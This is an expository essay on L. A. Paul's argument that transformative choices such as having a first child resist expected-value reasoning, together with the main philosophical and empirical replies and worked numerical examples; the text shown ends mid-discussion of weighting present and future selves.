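# L. A. Paul's Transformative Experience and its challenge to rational choice

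## The standard way to choose, and two kinds of change that disturb it

*Transformative Experience* (Oxford University Press, 2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, is about decisions that change the person who makes them. People commonly approach a large decision, such as whether to start a family or which career to take up, by imagining what each future would be like and picking the one they would rather live. Paul argues that this method cannot yield a rational choice for some of these decisions, because the person needs to know what a future life would be like in order to choose it, and can only find out by living it.

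The claim applies only to choices that rest on what the outcome will be like for the chooser. Someone who refuses to fight in a war because the war is unjust has a reason that does not depend on what soldiering feels like, and Paul agrees that such a refusal could be rational. As Krister Bykvist (2015) points out in a review of *Transformative Experience*, Paul sets moral reasons and objective values aside. She focuses on what she calls subjective value, which is the value, for a person, of what it is like to live an outcome. This covers more than pleasure and pain. The subjective value of being a doctor, for example, also depends on what it is like to have a doctor's beliefs, worries and desires.

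Paul thinks modern Western culture expects people to decide on this basis. In *Vampires and life decisions* (2014), a short piece for her publisher's blog, she describes the ideal of a rational person who takes charge of their future by looking inward, working out what they want their life to be like, and choosing accordingly.

### The expected-value procedure

Paul takes her standard of rational choice from decision theory, the formal study of how to choose when results are uncertain. She sets out the procedure in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), a companion paper to the book. A person lists the acts open to them and each act's possible outcomes. They give every outcome a utility, a number for how much they value it, and a credence, their degree of belief that the outcome will follow if they perform the act. They multiply each utility by its credence and add up the products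 for each act. The sum is the act's expected value, and the rational choice is the act with the highest expected value.

One of Paul's examples is a dinner. A diner at an unfamiliar restaurant in the American Midwest can have a plainly cooked steak or an unusually flavored seafood dish, which might be delicious and might be chewy and fishy. Paul gives no numbers, but it is easy to supply some for illustration. Say the steak is certain to be decent and is worth 5. The diner thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the seafood is good, which would be worth 10, and a 0.4 chance that it is bad, which would be worth −5. Then:

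Steak: 1 × 5 = 5

Seafood: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −5) = 6 − 2 = 4

The diner orders steak. With these values, seafood is the better order only if the chance of a good dish is above two thirds, so the diner could choose differently if the restaurant had a Michelin star or two.

The diner does not know how the seafood will turn out, and credences represent that uncertainty. But the diner has eaten both good and bad seafood dinners, and so knows roughly how good or bad one can be. The diner can use those memories to imagine what eating each plate would be like and judge what it would be worth. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, identifies this mental simulation as one of the assumptions on which Paul's argument rests. This simulation requires past experience of the same kind. Paul allows for approximation and honest error in the resulting values.

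Paul also assumes that utilities are real psychological quantities, such as the strength of a preference, and that rationality governs how a person deliberates as well as what they choose. Economists who work with revealed preference, by contrast, call choices rational when the preferences behind them satisfy certain axioms, without requiring that anyone consult an inner measure of utility. And Villiger notes that if all that mattered were whether a choice maximized expected utility, a person who resolved to try for a child if it rained on their next birthday could still be rational. Paul's problem is therefore a problem for a way of deliberating. It is less serious for theorists who never recommended deliberating that way, though they also offer less help to someone trying to decide.

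### Epistemic transformation

People cannot mentally simulate some outcomes, because nothing they have lived through resembles them. Paul illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. In Jackson's *What Mary Didn't Know* (1986), Mary grows up in a black-and-white room and learns, from black-and-white books and television, everything there is to know about the physical world, including all the science of color and the brain. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. Jackson holds that only then does she learn what it is like to see red.

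Jackson wanted the story to refute physicalism, the thesis that the world is entirely physical. He argued that Mary knew all the physical facts and still lacked something, so some facts must not be physical. The philosopher David Lewis resisted this conclusion in *What Experience Teaches* (1988), arguing that knowing what an experience is like is an ability to remember, imagine and recognize it, rather than knowledge of a fact.

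Paul takes no side, because on either account Mary could not have had the knowledge before she left the room. But she uses the case differently from Jackson, who claimed that Mary would not *know* what red is like, whatever she could imagine. Paul's argument depends on the limits of Mary's imagination, because people use imagination to put a value on a possible future. If Mary could accurately imagine seeing red before she left the room, that would undermine Paul's argument but not Jackson's.

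Mary undergoes an epistemic transformation ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). She learns what a kind of experience is like, which she could learn only by having it. Before her release, she also does not know whether seeing red will delight or terrify her. Jackson's Mary might be able to work that out from her complete knowledge of neuroscience, so Paul stipulates that her own Mary, like ordinary people, cannot. Even if Mary knew that she would feel joy, she would not know what joy at the sight of red is like or how intense it would be. If she had to decide whether to leave the room, she therefore could not judge how much leaving would be worth to her.

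Lewis gave a more everyday example, Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread he had never tasted. He held that no description could teach him its taste. Hearing that it resembles Marmite, another yeast spread, would help only if he had eaten Marmite. Paul puts Vegemite on a breakfast menu next to orange marmalade. A visitor to Australia who has eaten marmalade for years but never tried Vegemite can assign a value to the marmalade toast but not to the Vegemite toast, and so cannot calculate the expected value of ordering the Vegemite.

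The barrier is practical. In a postscript to *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, Lewis has an imaginary opponent concede that a person could learn the taste without eating Vegemite if something else produced the same experience, or counterfeit traces of it. Paul's summary of her book, *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (2019), likewise describes the need for first-hand experience as a physical necessity.

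Some philosophers have since asked whether such knowledge is all or nothing. *Knowing what it's like* (*Philosophical Perspectives*, 2023) argues that Lewis did know something about the taste of Vegemite, because knowledge of this kind ranges from exact to approximate. Yuri Cath uses the same idea against Paul in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*. Perhaps a person cannot know *exactly* what an experience will be like beforehand, and needs to know *roughly* what it will be like in order to choose. These claims can both be true without creating a problem, because Paul's argument requires a single degree of knowledge that is both necessary for the choice and impossible to have before it.

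I think the Marmite example already gives some ground here.

Anyone who has eaten one yeast spread can put a rough value on another, so the open question is how similar the earlier experience has to be. The objection doesn't seem to apply to Mary, who has never seen any color. But in the book's afterword, Bykvist reports, Paul finds it more plausible that only some features of an experience affect its subjective value. Bykvist infers that a person may already have encountered those features in other experiences, and so could value the new one at least roughly. In a 2025 interview with tim.blog, Paul still held that theory and words can't convey all of an experience's content, but a person may not need all of it to assign a rough value.

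### Personal transformation

Tasting Vegemite changes a person little, but some experiences cause a personal transformation, which is a deep change in someone's core preferences or in what it is like to be them. In the précis, Paul grants that someone who has changed in this way is strictly the same person, but has a different self and cares about different things.

Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for an experience that is both epistemically and personally transformative for the person who has it, because of what is at stake when the two changes happen together. In a talk, *The Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagines choosing between pineapple and durian for breakfast in Thailand. She likes pineapple but has never tried durian, which some people adore and others find repulsive, so she cannot choose by asking which taste she prefers. But she can flip a coin, or try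 the durian for the sake of trying it, since a bad breakfast matters little. A personal transformation that someone could accurately foresee would matter more, but they could at least picture the life on offer. When an experience is transformative in both ways, the person has to make a lasting choice without being able to picture the life that follows or the self who will live it. In a passage that Bykvist quotes, Paul calls the problem "doubly serious" because people who do not know what the experience is like also do not know how it will change their preferences.

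In the précis, Paul treats the new knowledge as a cause of the personal change. Learning what the experience is like lets a person discover more about it, and these discoveries change what they value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* allows that the personal change might simply accompany the new knowledge, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists the order of the changes among the questions for experiment. The decision problem does not seem to depend on the answer, since the chooser faces both changes either way. Lewis had already written about knowledge that only comes from experience, and Edna Ullmann-Margalit about decisions that transform the person who makes them. Villiger credits Paul with combining these themes into one problem about choice.

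### The vampire's offer

Paul opens the book with an invented case in which both changes are extreme. In the first chapter, *Becoming a Vampire*, a person has one chance to become a vampire, and the change is permanent. A painless bite would make them immortal, strong, fast and elegant, and give them a range of new senses. They would have to avoid sunlight and drink blood, but the blood can come from cows and chickens, so they would not have to kill people. All of the person's friends, who had similar interests and lives, have accepted the offer and love being vampires. The friends say that life has a meaning it never had before, but that they cannot explain why to a human because only a vampire can know what it is like.

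Someone deciding whether to become a vampire might start by trying to imagine the life. Nothing in human experience is close enough to work from, so they cannot compare a vampire's life with their own. This is as much a problem for refusing as for accepting, and staying human does not win by default when the comparison fails. Someone who refuses because they think they would hate it has put a value on an outcome they cannot imagine, and does not know what they are passing up.

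The chooser's remaining evidence is the unanimous testimony of friends who used to resemble the chooser. But these friends learned what being a vampire is like through a bite that may also have changed what they value. When a friend calls the new life wonderful, the friend is judging by a vampire's preferences, and the chooser still has human ones. In the précis, Dracula makes the offer at midnight, and his charming minions are among the witnesses. Paul wonders whether the brutality of the bite has twisted their desires, and remarks that vampires have a poor reputation for honesty. But even sincere vampires would give the same testimony and raise the same doubt about whether their values have changed.

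The bite would presumably lead the chooser, like their friends, to approve of having become a vampire. In her piece for the publisher's blog, Paul asks whether the decision should rest on the assessment the person makes as a human or the one they would make as a vampire.

Ignorance and changed values are separate difficulties, since either can arise without the other. Suppose a potion let a human experience a vampire's life for an hour without altering their preferences. They would then know what it is like. They might recoil from it, yet know that they would love it after the bite, and they would still have to decide whether to follow their present preferences or their later ones. Now suppose instead that the bite left everyone's preferences unchanged. The testimony of friends who had become vampires and liked it would then be excellent evidence, because their tastes would still be similar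 to the chooser's, but the chooser would still not know what being a vampire is like.

Paul's conclusion is narrower than the story may suggest. She denies only that a human can rationally accept or refuse by weighing up what the two lives would be like. She accepts that testimony carries information and that a person could decide in some other way, for instance by relying only on general facts about how people respond to such changes, though she finds this unsatisfying because it leaves out what the person cared about.

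Paul holds that ordinary life contains choices with the same structure as the choice to become a vampire. Her examples include going to college, joining the military, becoming a lawyer, emigrating to a country with a very different culture, and having a first child. In the 2014 talk she adds a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant, which would allow him to hear. She says only that such experiences *can* be transformative, because a transformative experience has to be new to the person who has it. Some of these choices are also less reversible than they look. A soldier can leave the army but cannot undo the experience of serving in it. Villiger reports that several critics accept that nobody can simulate becoming a vampire, or seeing red for the first time, but deny that this holds for most real choices, which have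 something in common with experiences people already know.

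## Assigning a value to the unknown: the choice to have a first child

Paul works out her argument most fully for parenthood. In her companion paper, Paul imagines a couple without children who have the health and money to raise one. If they choose by picturing life with a child and life without, Paul argues, their choice cannot be rational, whichever way they decide. The argument has six steps:

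1. To choose rationally, a person must be able to give at least approximate values to the outcomes that matter to the choice.
2. The prospective parent wants to choose by the subjective value of having a child.
3. A person can work out a subjective value only by mental simulation, and can simulate only the kinds of experience they have had.
4. Having a first child is a new kind of experience.
5. So no value that the prospective parent assigns to having a child is rationally acceptable, even as an approximation.
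6. So the prospective parent cannot rationally choose either option on this basis.

Paul supports the fourth step by pointing out that before having a first child, nobody has seen and touched their own newborn, or lived through the pregnancy, birth and exhaustion that come with one. Both parents also undergo hormonal changes that babysitting does not produce. Even a parent who reacts with numb shock is having a new experience. Because prospective parents cannot tell what having the child will be like, they also cannot tell how it will affect the rest of their lives, such as whether they will care less about their careers or love their partners more.

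Paul allows rough estimates, but in the fifth step she claims that the chooser cannot make even a rough one. She compares the chooser to someone who holds a lottery ticket without knowing what the prize is. That person might know the odds exactly and still have no idea what the ticket is worth.

Choosing to stay childless fails in the same way, just as refusing the vampire's offer did. Someone who decides against children because they would miss their lazy weekends has put a value on parenthood, just like someone who expects a baby to complete their life.

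Either of them might turn out to be right, but a lucky guess does not make the choice rational. Paul borrows a comparison from the decision theorist Paul Weirich, in which a traveler takes the train because of an irrational belief that the plane will crash. The decision follows from the belief but is still irrational.

Paul does not say that it is wrong to have children or to remain childless. She asks people to be honest about their reasons, and thinks that parents who say they knew they would be happy are rationalizing. She also accepts that the grief of people who cannot conceive is not rational by this standard if they wanted a child for what parenthood would be like, though she adds that it is not wrong, blameworthy or "subjectively unreasonable".

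### Deciding around the gap

Decision theorists have rules for people who cannot assign probabilities. A cautious chooser can use maximin and pick the act whose worst outcome is least bad. An optimist can use maximax and pick the act with the best possible outcome. In the earlier dinner example, steak is worth 5 and seafood is worth either 10 or −5. Maximin selects the steak, because 5 is better than −5, and maximax selects the seafood, because 10 is better than 5. Both rules work without probabilities but require values for the outcomes. A visitor who has never eaten anything like Vegemite lacks those values and so cannot apply either rule, and the same is true of the prospective parent.

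The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested to Paul that the visitor could list the outcomes as "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting". Paul answers that the visitor still would not know how intense each experience would be. The best choice can depend on that intensity, even when the labels stay the same. Suppose marmalade is worth 5, disgusting Vegemite is worth −4, and the two Vegemite outcomes are equally likely. If delicious Vegemite is worth 8, Vegemite has an expected value of 2 and the visitor should have marmalade. If delicious Vegemite is worth 20, Vegemite has an expected value of 8 and the visitor should try it.

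Weirich also describes more tolerant standards, which let a person work with a range of possible utilities. Paul replies that a prospective parent has no reasonable way to limit the range.

A person could also try to decide using only the reasons they know. Paul replies that the unknown value might swamp those reasons. Suppose someone values passing on their genes at 10. If living as a parent turned out to be worth −50 or 50 to them, the 10 would make little difference. A known reason can also swamp an unknown value. If Australia's tourism promoters paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, a visitor could rationally take the money, however bad the taste. Paul doubts that any known reason is large enough to swamp the unknown value of being a parent.

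### How new is a first child?

Several philosophers reject the fourth step, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out their arguments. Harman points to people who have cared for a much younger sibling almost as a parent would, or have watched a close friend become a parent. Krishnamurthy argues that people can learn what having a child is like from experiences that have something in common with it, such as babysitting or even raising a cat. Sharadin argues that the feel of parenthood depends on facts such as being short of sleep and money, which many graduate students have experienced. A person can therefore assemble a picture of parenthood from parts they already know.

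Sharadin's method works better for some parts of parenthood than for others. Tiredness and lack of money are familiar, but they are mostly drawbacks. Paul thinks the new part is attachment to one's own child, and a picture that leaves it out will make parenthood look worse than it may be.

Paul replies to Harman that someone with enough similar experience may indeed have known what parenthood would be like. For that person, a first child would not be epistemically transformative, because the transformation had already happened. This reply is consistent with her definition, but it weakens the argument in two ways. First, the conclusion now applies only to people without such experience, and nobody knows how many there are. The parenthood paper had concluded without qualification that "you" cannot choose this way, and had listed having "much younger siblings" among the experiences that differ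 in kind from having a child. Second, the fourth step becomes hard to test, because any prospective parent who turns out to have known what parenthood would be like no longer falls under the claim.

One difficulty for Harman's objection is that a person would seem to need to know what raising a child is like before they could know that raising a brother was similar enough. Someone who has had the right experience may therefore be unable to tell that it was the right one.

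### Can imagination make up the difference?

Amy Kind, also discussed in the Stanford entry, accepts that parenthood is harder to imagine than a first evening of babysitting, but thinks the difference is one of degree. Someone with a good imagination could start from babysitting and scale up. On this view, the third step is too strict, because a person can simulate an experience without having had one of the same kind. The proposal is less helpful for someone like Mary, who has no experience to scale up from.

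Nomy Arpaly agrees that the obstacle is imagination but is more pessimistic about how well people imagine. She argues that they miss important details and trust what they imagine too much. A depressed person's family, for example, may refuse to believe the person's reports because they imagine depression wrongly. Paul could accept most of this, since she claims only that the barrier is practical. Knowledge that a perfect imagination could reach is not much use to someone with an ordinary one, who won't find out how accurate it was until the child arrives.

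Psychologists have measured how accurate such predictions are, though rarely with Paul's question in mind. In a typical study, some participants predict how happy they will be after an event, and others report how happy they are once it has happened. The gap between predicted and reported happiness is the forecasting error. Mathony and Messerli (2022), in *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, used these studies to test whether people predict their happiness less accurately for transformative experiences than for familiar ones.

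They began with 84 studies from an earlier meta-analysis and sorted them by whether the event was transformative, as a serious illness might be, or not, as with a football game. They dropped studies that did not fit, including the roughly 30% that asked about the intensity of particular emotions instead of happiness. That left four studies of transformative experiences, with 926 participants, and 44 of non-transformative ones, with 4,104. They averaged the size of the errors in each group, so that overestimates and underestimates would not cancel out, and gave larger studies more weight.

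The average error was 0.71 standard deviations for transformative experiences and 0.70 for the others, both medium-sized. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49). An equivalence test showed that any difference was smaller than 0.24, the lowest threshold for a clinically relevant effect that the authors could find. They conclude that the transformative nature of an experience is not what makes simulation go wrong.

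This is the only direct test of Paul's third step among the replies discussed here, and it counts against her, but four studies are weak support for a claim about transformative experience in general. Such studies are rare partly because experimenters can seldom produce these experiences on demand, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. The statistical test also counts participants rather than studies, so its apparent precision does not show that a fifth kind of event would give the same result. A happiness rating may also leave out part of what Paul means by subjective value. Mathony and Messerli argue that the two should at least rise and fall together, but they admit that participants may have forecast from general knowledge, without imagining what the experience would be like.

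Paul could add that a belief can be accurate without being well grounded, as a lucky guess is. That reply works for a single guess, but it is less convincing if, over thousands of cases, people forecast new experiences as accurately as the familiar ones she thinks they can choose rationally. But forecasts of both kinds were poor. On a poster about the study, Mathony and Messerli suggest that the same biases distort both, or that people remember familiar experiences badly. Either explanation would make parenthood less of a special case, because it would cast doubt on ordinary choices too.

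Almost everyone also values some outcomes without simulating them. Few people have been attacked by a shark, yet nobody needs the experience to decide rationally against it. Villiger notes that such cases are exceptions to the requirement of mental simulation, but it is hard to explain why the exceptions stop there. If a person can know that a shark attack would be terrible, it is odd that they should know nothing about the value of something slightly less extreme. *Transformative experiences, rational decisions and shark attacks*, a 2024 paper, proposes that people can partly project what traumatic experiences are like, and that a transformative choice is a problem only when it could satisfy some of the person's new core preferences and frustrate others. The choice to become a parent would still be a problem under this proposal.

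### What decision theory is for

The first step depends on Paul's view that decision theory is a guide to deliberation and that the utilities it uses are psychologically real. She acknowledges that many sophisticated theorists use the theory to evaluate choices, not to make them, and says that she is not criticizing the theory itself. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew also separates deliberative from justificatory decision theory.

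Yoaav Isaacs argues that Paul's challenge leaves standard decision theory intact. As Villiger summarizes the reply, people choose on their current preferences, and they can know what these are without first working out their utilities. A couple who prefer having a child can therefore act on that preference. They face a great deal of uncertainty, which the theory is designed to handle.

John Collins argues, relatedly, that Paul must take utilities to be something beyond a person's preferences, because only then would a failure of simulation cut people off from what they prefer. Paul denies that she needs this assumption. In her view, someone who cannot grasp what an outcome is like lacks real preferences about it as well as utilities.

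So the disagreement comes down to whether a person can have a genuine preference about a life they cannot picture. People certainly seem to. Paul's own paper describes couples who decide to have a baby because of a "deep desire" for children, before they have any. She has to say that this desire is not the kind of preference that can make a choice rational. Khan (2021), in *Rational preference in transformative experiences*, objects that she has built imaginative acquaintance into her definition of a rational preference, and I<br>

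think the objection is a fair one, since Isaacs can decline the definition. His reply is less help to a couple who have no settled preference yet. They are trying to form one, and a theory that takes preferences as given does not tell them how.

### How much the feel of a life matters

The second step is also open to challenge. In *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017) argue that Paul's problem arises only for a "texture fetishist", someone for whom an outcome's value depends very largely on the texture of experiencing it. Other people can often rank their options by what they already know, such as whether having a child fits their commitments.

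Villiger (2023), in *Rational transformative decision-making*, defends Paul against arguments of this kind. One of his targets is a study by Kevin Reuter and Michael Messerli. In their example, a woman gives 40% of the weight to whether her partner wants a child, 35% to money and 25% to what parenthood would be like for her. She scores each option from 0 to 1 on each criterion. Her partner wants a child, and money favors neither option. Leaving out the unknown criterion:

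Having a child: (0.40 × 1) + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.575

Staying childless: (0.40 × 0) + (0.35 × 0.5) = 0.175

The gap is 0.4, and the missing criterion can shift it by at most 0.25, so she can choose to have a child without knowing what it will be like. When Reuter and Messerli asked people to weight such criteria themselves, subjective value received an average weight of 17%.

Villiger replies that the example works only because the scores stop at 1. That cap rules out swamping from the start, but nothing caps how good or bad a life can be. The 17% is also doubtful. Chituc and colleagues, in *How the evaluability bias shapes transformative decisions*, found evidence that people give little weight to criteria they cannot assess, even ones they care about.

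A person also doesn't have to be a texture fetishist to care about extremes. Villiger observes that a couple who knew that a child would make them massively unhappy would most likely not have one, whatever their other reasons. That seems right, but it shows only that an extreme value would be decisive if the couple knew about it. Moving to a new town might also end in misery, and people do not usually conclude that they cannot rationally move. Swamping can block a choice only if the extreme outcomes are likely enough to take seriously, and Paul's argument gives no way to say how likely they are. In his later survey, Villiger lists how likely is likely enough as an open question.

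*Breaking Up Rationally*, a 2025 paper on ending relationships, avoids assigning a value to the unknown by ranking the reasons for a choice. The chooser considers moral values first and turns to other considerations only if moral values do not settle the matter. This helps when morality requires one option, but for most prospective parents it probably requires neither.

Villiger's own solution is to look for evidence that the unknown value is at least positive. He sets three conditions for someone who wants a child. First, the person's past desires for transformative outcomes have generally led to experiences with positive subjective value. Second, parents who had the same desire report that parenthood has positive subjective value for them. Third, the known, non-subjective value of having a child is at least as high as the total value of staying childless. If all three hold, having a child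 has the higher value, because its positive subjective value is added to a known value that already at least equals the value of staying childless.

The third condition is hard to meet. In Villiger's example, a childless life has negative value for the person, so even a modest known reason for having a child is enough. Someone who is content without children but would also like to have them needs known reasons that outweigh the entire value of that contented life. The first condition requires a record of past transformative choices, which a young adult may not have, and the second depends on what other parents say.

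## Repairing the calculation: other people's reports and the preferences of future selves

Other parents' reports are also the main evidence in Pettigrew's attempt to repair the expected-value calculation itself. Someone who does not know whether it will rain can list rain and no rain as separate states of the world, each with a probability, and Pettigrew treats a person's ignorance of their own utilities in the same way. A prospective parent can list "I would value being a parent highly" and "I would value it little" as two states, and give each a probability. This is fine-graining, so called because it splits each state of the world into finer ones. The expected utility of an act A becomes:

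EU(A) = Σ P(S & uᵢ ‖ A) × uᵢ(A & S)

Each uᵢ is a utility function that the person might turn out to have. P(S & uᵢ ‖ A) is their credence that, if they did A, the world would be in state S and uᵢ would be their utility function. The sum runs over every pairing of a state with a utility function.

Pettigrew imagines a survey of a large random sample from the chooser's own population, in which 70% of respondents assign a high utility to being a parent and 30% a low one. With no other evidence, the chooser might reasonably adopt credences of 0.7 and 0.3. Pettigrew attaches no numbers to "high" and "low", so suppose they are 10 and −12, and that staying childless is worth 2:

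Having a child: (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −12) = 7 − 3.6 = 3.4

Staying childless: 2

On these figures the chooser should have a child. But if the low value is −20, having a child comes to 7 − 6 = 1, and the chooser should stay childless. The answer changes when the low value is about −16.7, even though the percentages stay the same. The answer therefore depends on how bad parenthood is for the people who dislike it, and Paul says that nobody can grasp that intensity without the experience.

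Pettigrew's answer is that a utility is only a number. A person can list the possible numbers without knowing what any of the lives would feel like, and then collect evidence about which number is theirs. That seems right, but people who answer a survey with "high" or "low" have not supplied a number. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, goes some way towards supplying one by comparing parenthood with other things people value. One group of parents, 10% of the total, values it above every other experience in their lives, at 10. Another 60% find it good, but no better than requited love, close friendship or a successful career, and value it at 3. The remaining 30% would rather not have had the experience, and value it at −12. The expected utility is then:

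(0.1 × 10) + (0.6 × 3) + (0.3 × −12) = 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8

Parenthood is still good for 70% of parents, but someone who values a childless life at 2 should now stay childless. Parents' comparisons of parenthood with love, friendship and work help because a childless person may already know those things. But the comparisons are an imperfect guide, since becoming a parent may have changed how much these parents value their careers.

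### When testimony is enough

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, defend a similar repair. They distinguish knowing what an experience is like from estimating its value, and argue that Paul has shown only that people lack that knowledge. In their main example, Jackson's Mary reads about a funfair attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers an experience that almost none of them has had before. Entry is free, and thousands of customers have all said that they greatly valued the experience. Mary has no idea what happens inside, but she can rationally expect to value the experience and go in.

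As with the shark attack, people can put a value on heroin or torture without having experienced either, because they have heard from those who have. They can also learn by watching others. Mary has never drunk alcohol, but if she sees film of a drunk woman laughing and telling her friends how much she loves them, she can tell that the woman is enjoying herself.

Paul accepts part of this. Dougherty and colleagues report that she agreed, in conversation, that Mary can rationally rely on testimony about the Mystery Closet and about a simplified durian, which half of the people who try it quite like and half find slightly nauseating. She still objects that people's valuations of many transformative experiences vary widely. Her agreement about the durian is a substantial concession, because that case has the same structure as Pettigrew's survey. If Mary can choose rationally there, then not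 knowing which group she will join does not by itself prevent rational choice. The difficulty has to come from how far apart the groups are, how much is at stake, or how poor the evidence is.

Dougherty and colleagues argue that poor evidence is a familiar problem, not one specific to new experiences. They borrow an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, in which a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a second tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Even people who know exactly what toothpaste is like would find it hard to say how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. Some theorists respond by allowing a range of probabilities instead of a single one. With the values of 10 and −12, having a child beats staying childless only if the chance of the high value is above about 64%, so a person whose evidence supports anything from 50% to 80% gets no single answer.

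If Paul's argument worked, it would also apply to many ordinary choices. When someone asks Mary on a first date, she should give some small credence to accepting eventually leading to parenthood. She would need a utility for that outcome to calculate whether to go, and on Paul's account she can't assign one. Paul has since concentrated on high-stakes choices, which avoids this odd result, but she then has to explain why the stakes matter.

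### Sally and the surveys

Paul's explanation is that choosing authentically, in her sense, requires a person to assess their own preferences from the first-person point of view and not defer to others. In the parenthood paper, she considers someone who sets aside what they imagine having a child would be like and relies on statistics. She divides parents into those who are better off than they would have been without children and those who are worse off, and divides childless people into those who are better or worse off than they would have been with children. If most parents were better off and most childless people were worse off, it might seem rational to have a child on those grounds alone.

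The research Paul cited, published between 1989 and 2013, did not support that assumption. On many measures, parents with children at home had lower average life satisfaction than other people. The sociologist Robin Simon found no group of parents with higher overall emotional well-being than non-parents, whether she sorted them by income, marital status, gender, race or education. Parents whose children had left home did not have higher well-being either. Psychologists' results were more mixed. A 2004 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found lower well-being among parents, while a 2013 study by Katherine Nelson and colleagues found higher life satisfaction among fathers but not mothers.

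Paul called this evidence mixed and controversial. It also doesn't quite measure what her groups require, which is whether a particular parent fared better than that same person would have without a child. Surveys instead compare parents with other people who don't have children.

Paul then imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy. Sally decides to stay childless because the statistics show that this will maximize her utility. Paul finds the decision bizarre, since Sally's own preferences seem to play no part in it. Lisa, who has never wanted a child, makes the same decision for the same reason. Paul thinks Lisa is merely lucky that the evidence matches her own preference. In a passage of the book that Pettigrew quotes, Paul warns of a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality" rather than by personal deliberation.

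Pettigrew denies that someone like Sally is deferring to the majority. If she learned that everyone in the survey had drastically different tastes from hers in every other part of life, she would reasonably abandon the credences she had based on it. Someone who simply wanted to follow the majority would have no reason to do so. Sally uses other people's utilities as evidence about her own, and calculates with her own. Someone who defers to a moral code calculates with values that may not be theirs.

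Dougherty and colleagues add that deliberation can be "first-personal" in two senses. A person can imagine an experience from the inside, or aim to satisfy their own desires. They think authenticity plausibly requires the second, which a person can do with the help of testimony.

These replies seem to answer the charge of deference, and they also suggest that Sally has given up too easily. Pettigrew's chooser adopts the survey's percentages only when there is no other evidence, and Sally has some. She has wanted a child for years, and parents who once felt as she does may be happier than parents in general. Paul objected in 2015 that researchers did not yet have data detailed enough for such individual predictions. She also suspected that better data would only partly solve this problem, because placing oneself in the right group requires self-knowledge that comes only with the experience.

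Villiger reads Paul's requirement more strictly. On his reading, a person who miraculously knew the value of parenthood, without having simulated it, would still not choose authentically. If so, the authenticity objection no longer depends on ignorance, and no amount of evidence could answer it. Paul would need a separate argument that it matters how a person comes to know the value.

In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) grants that expert advice can supply the missing value, but says that it does not help people understand the option they are choosing. Paul thinks this matters because such choices involve sacrifices. A woman who expects motherhood to slow her career may want to understand what she would gain and why it is worth it. That is a good reason to want more than a number, but the expected-utility calculation needs only the number, so Paul's point does not show that a choice based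 on that number is irrational.

### Gaps in the evidence

The philosopher Sarah Moss doubts that group statistics give people knowledge of their own chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry uses childbirth as an example. Suppose half of those who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who may decline one does not know that their chance is 50%. Prospective parents belong to many such groups, defined by age, temperament or family support, and cannot check the figures for all of them. According to Moss, a probability can be a reason for acting only if the person knows it. When the stakes are high, she argues, they must be able to rule out the groups with different figures.

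Pettigrew agrees that people should not simply copy one statistic into their credences. He proposes that they include their doubt about whether it applies to them in the calculation. Suppose an anxious person knows that 70% of all parents report a high value, and thinks the figure for anxious parents is equally likely to be 70% or 40%. Their credence in a high value should be 0.55. If a high value is 10 and a low value is −12, having a child has an expected utility of 5.5 − 5.4 = 0.1, and they should stay childless.

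He thinks requiring knowledge sets the standard too high. Almost nobody knows all the causes that affect the chance of rain in the next ten minutes, but people still have to decide whether to carry an umbrella. Moss's objection would apply equally to a doctor who chooses a treatment from trial results, so even if it succeeds, it does not identify a problem peculiar to transformative experience.

A chooser may also be unable to list all the outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, argue that epistemic transformation is best understood this way, since not knowing which of several known outcomes will follow is too ordinary to deserve the name. In their view, a person who undergoes an epistemic transformation becomes aware of possibilities they had not considered. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness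 that still lets them function reasonably well, or realize that their enjoyment of company now depends on how sociable their child is.

Steele and Stefánsson propose that the chooser add a catch-all to the list of possible outcomes, standing for whatever the chooser has not thought of. To value it, the chooser asks how a more aware self, with otherwise the same preferences and beliefs, would value it. Suppose the chooser has a credence of 0.6 that this self would value the catch-all at 5, and 0.4 that this self would value it at −10. Its value for the chooser now is (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × −10) = −1. They conclude that a person can choose rationally despite limited awareness.

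The method shows how to use credences about the more aware self, but not where to get them. The most likely source is again testimony from people who have had the experience. Steele and Stefánsson restrict the rule to future selves whom the chooser regards as more aware and not worse in some other way, and they admit that the rule may rarely apply. A parent who now cares about different things, for example, may not be just a better-informed version of the person who made the choice.

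### Whose preferences count?

Even someone who knew exactly how they would feel as a parent would have to decide whether to choose by their present preferences or their future ones. Paul points out that people seem content after a frontal lobotomy, and that this is no reason to have one. The operation produces the contentment, much as the bite might produce the vampires' enthusiasm. In Pettigrew's less extreme example, someone values time with friends more than time with family, and knows that having a child would reverse this. They should stay childless according to their present preferences, but they would be glad of a child if they had one.

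Pettigrew's solution is to count both. He gives a person a separate utility function for each moment of their life, and values a possible life by a weighted sum:

U = β₁u₁ + β₂u₂ + … + βₙuₙ

Each u is the value that the self at one moment places on that life, and each β is the weight that the chooser gives to that self. For a simple illustration, take one present self and one future self, with weights that add up to 1. The present self values parenthood at 2 and childlessness at 8. The self who becomes a parent values parenthood at 9, and the self who stays childless still values childlessness at 8. If the present self's weight is w:

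Having a child: 2w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 7w

Staying childless: 8w + 8(1 − w) = 8

Having a child wins only if w is below 1/7. With equal weights, the totals are 5.5 and 8.

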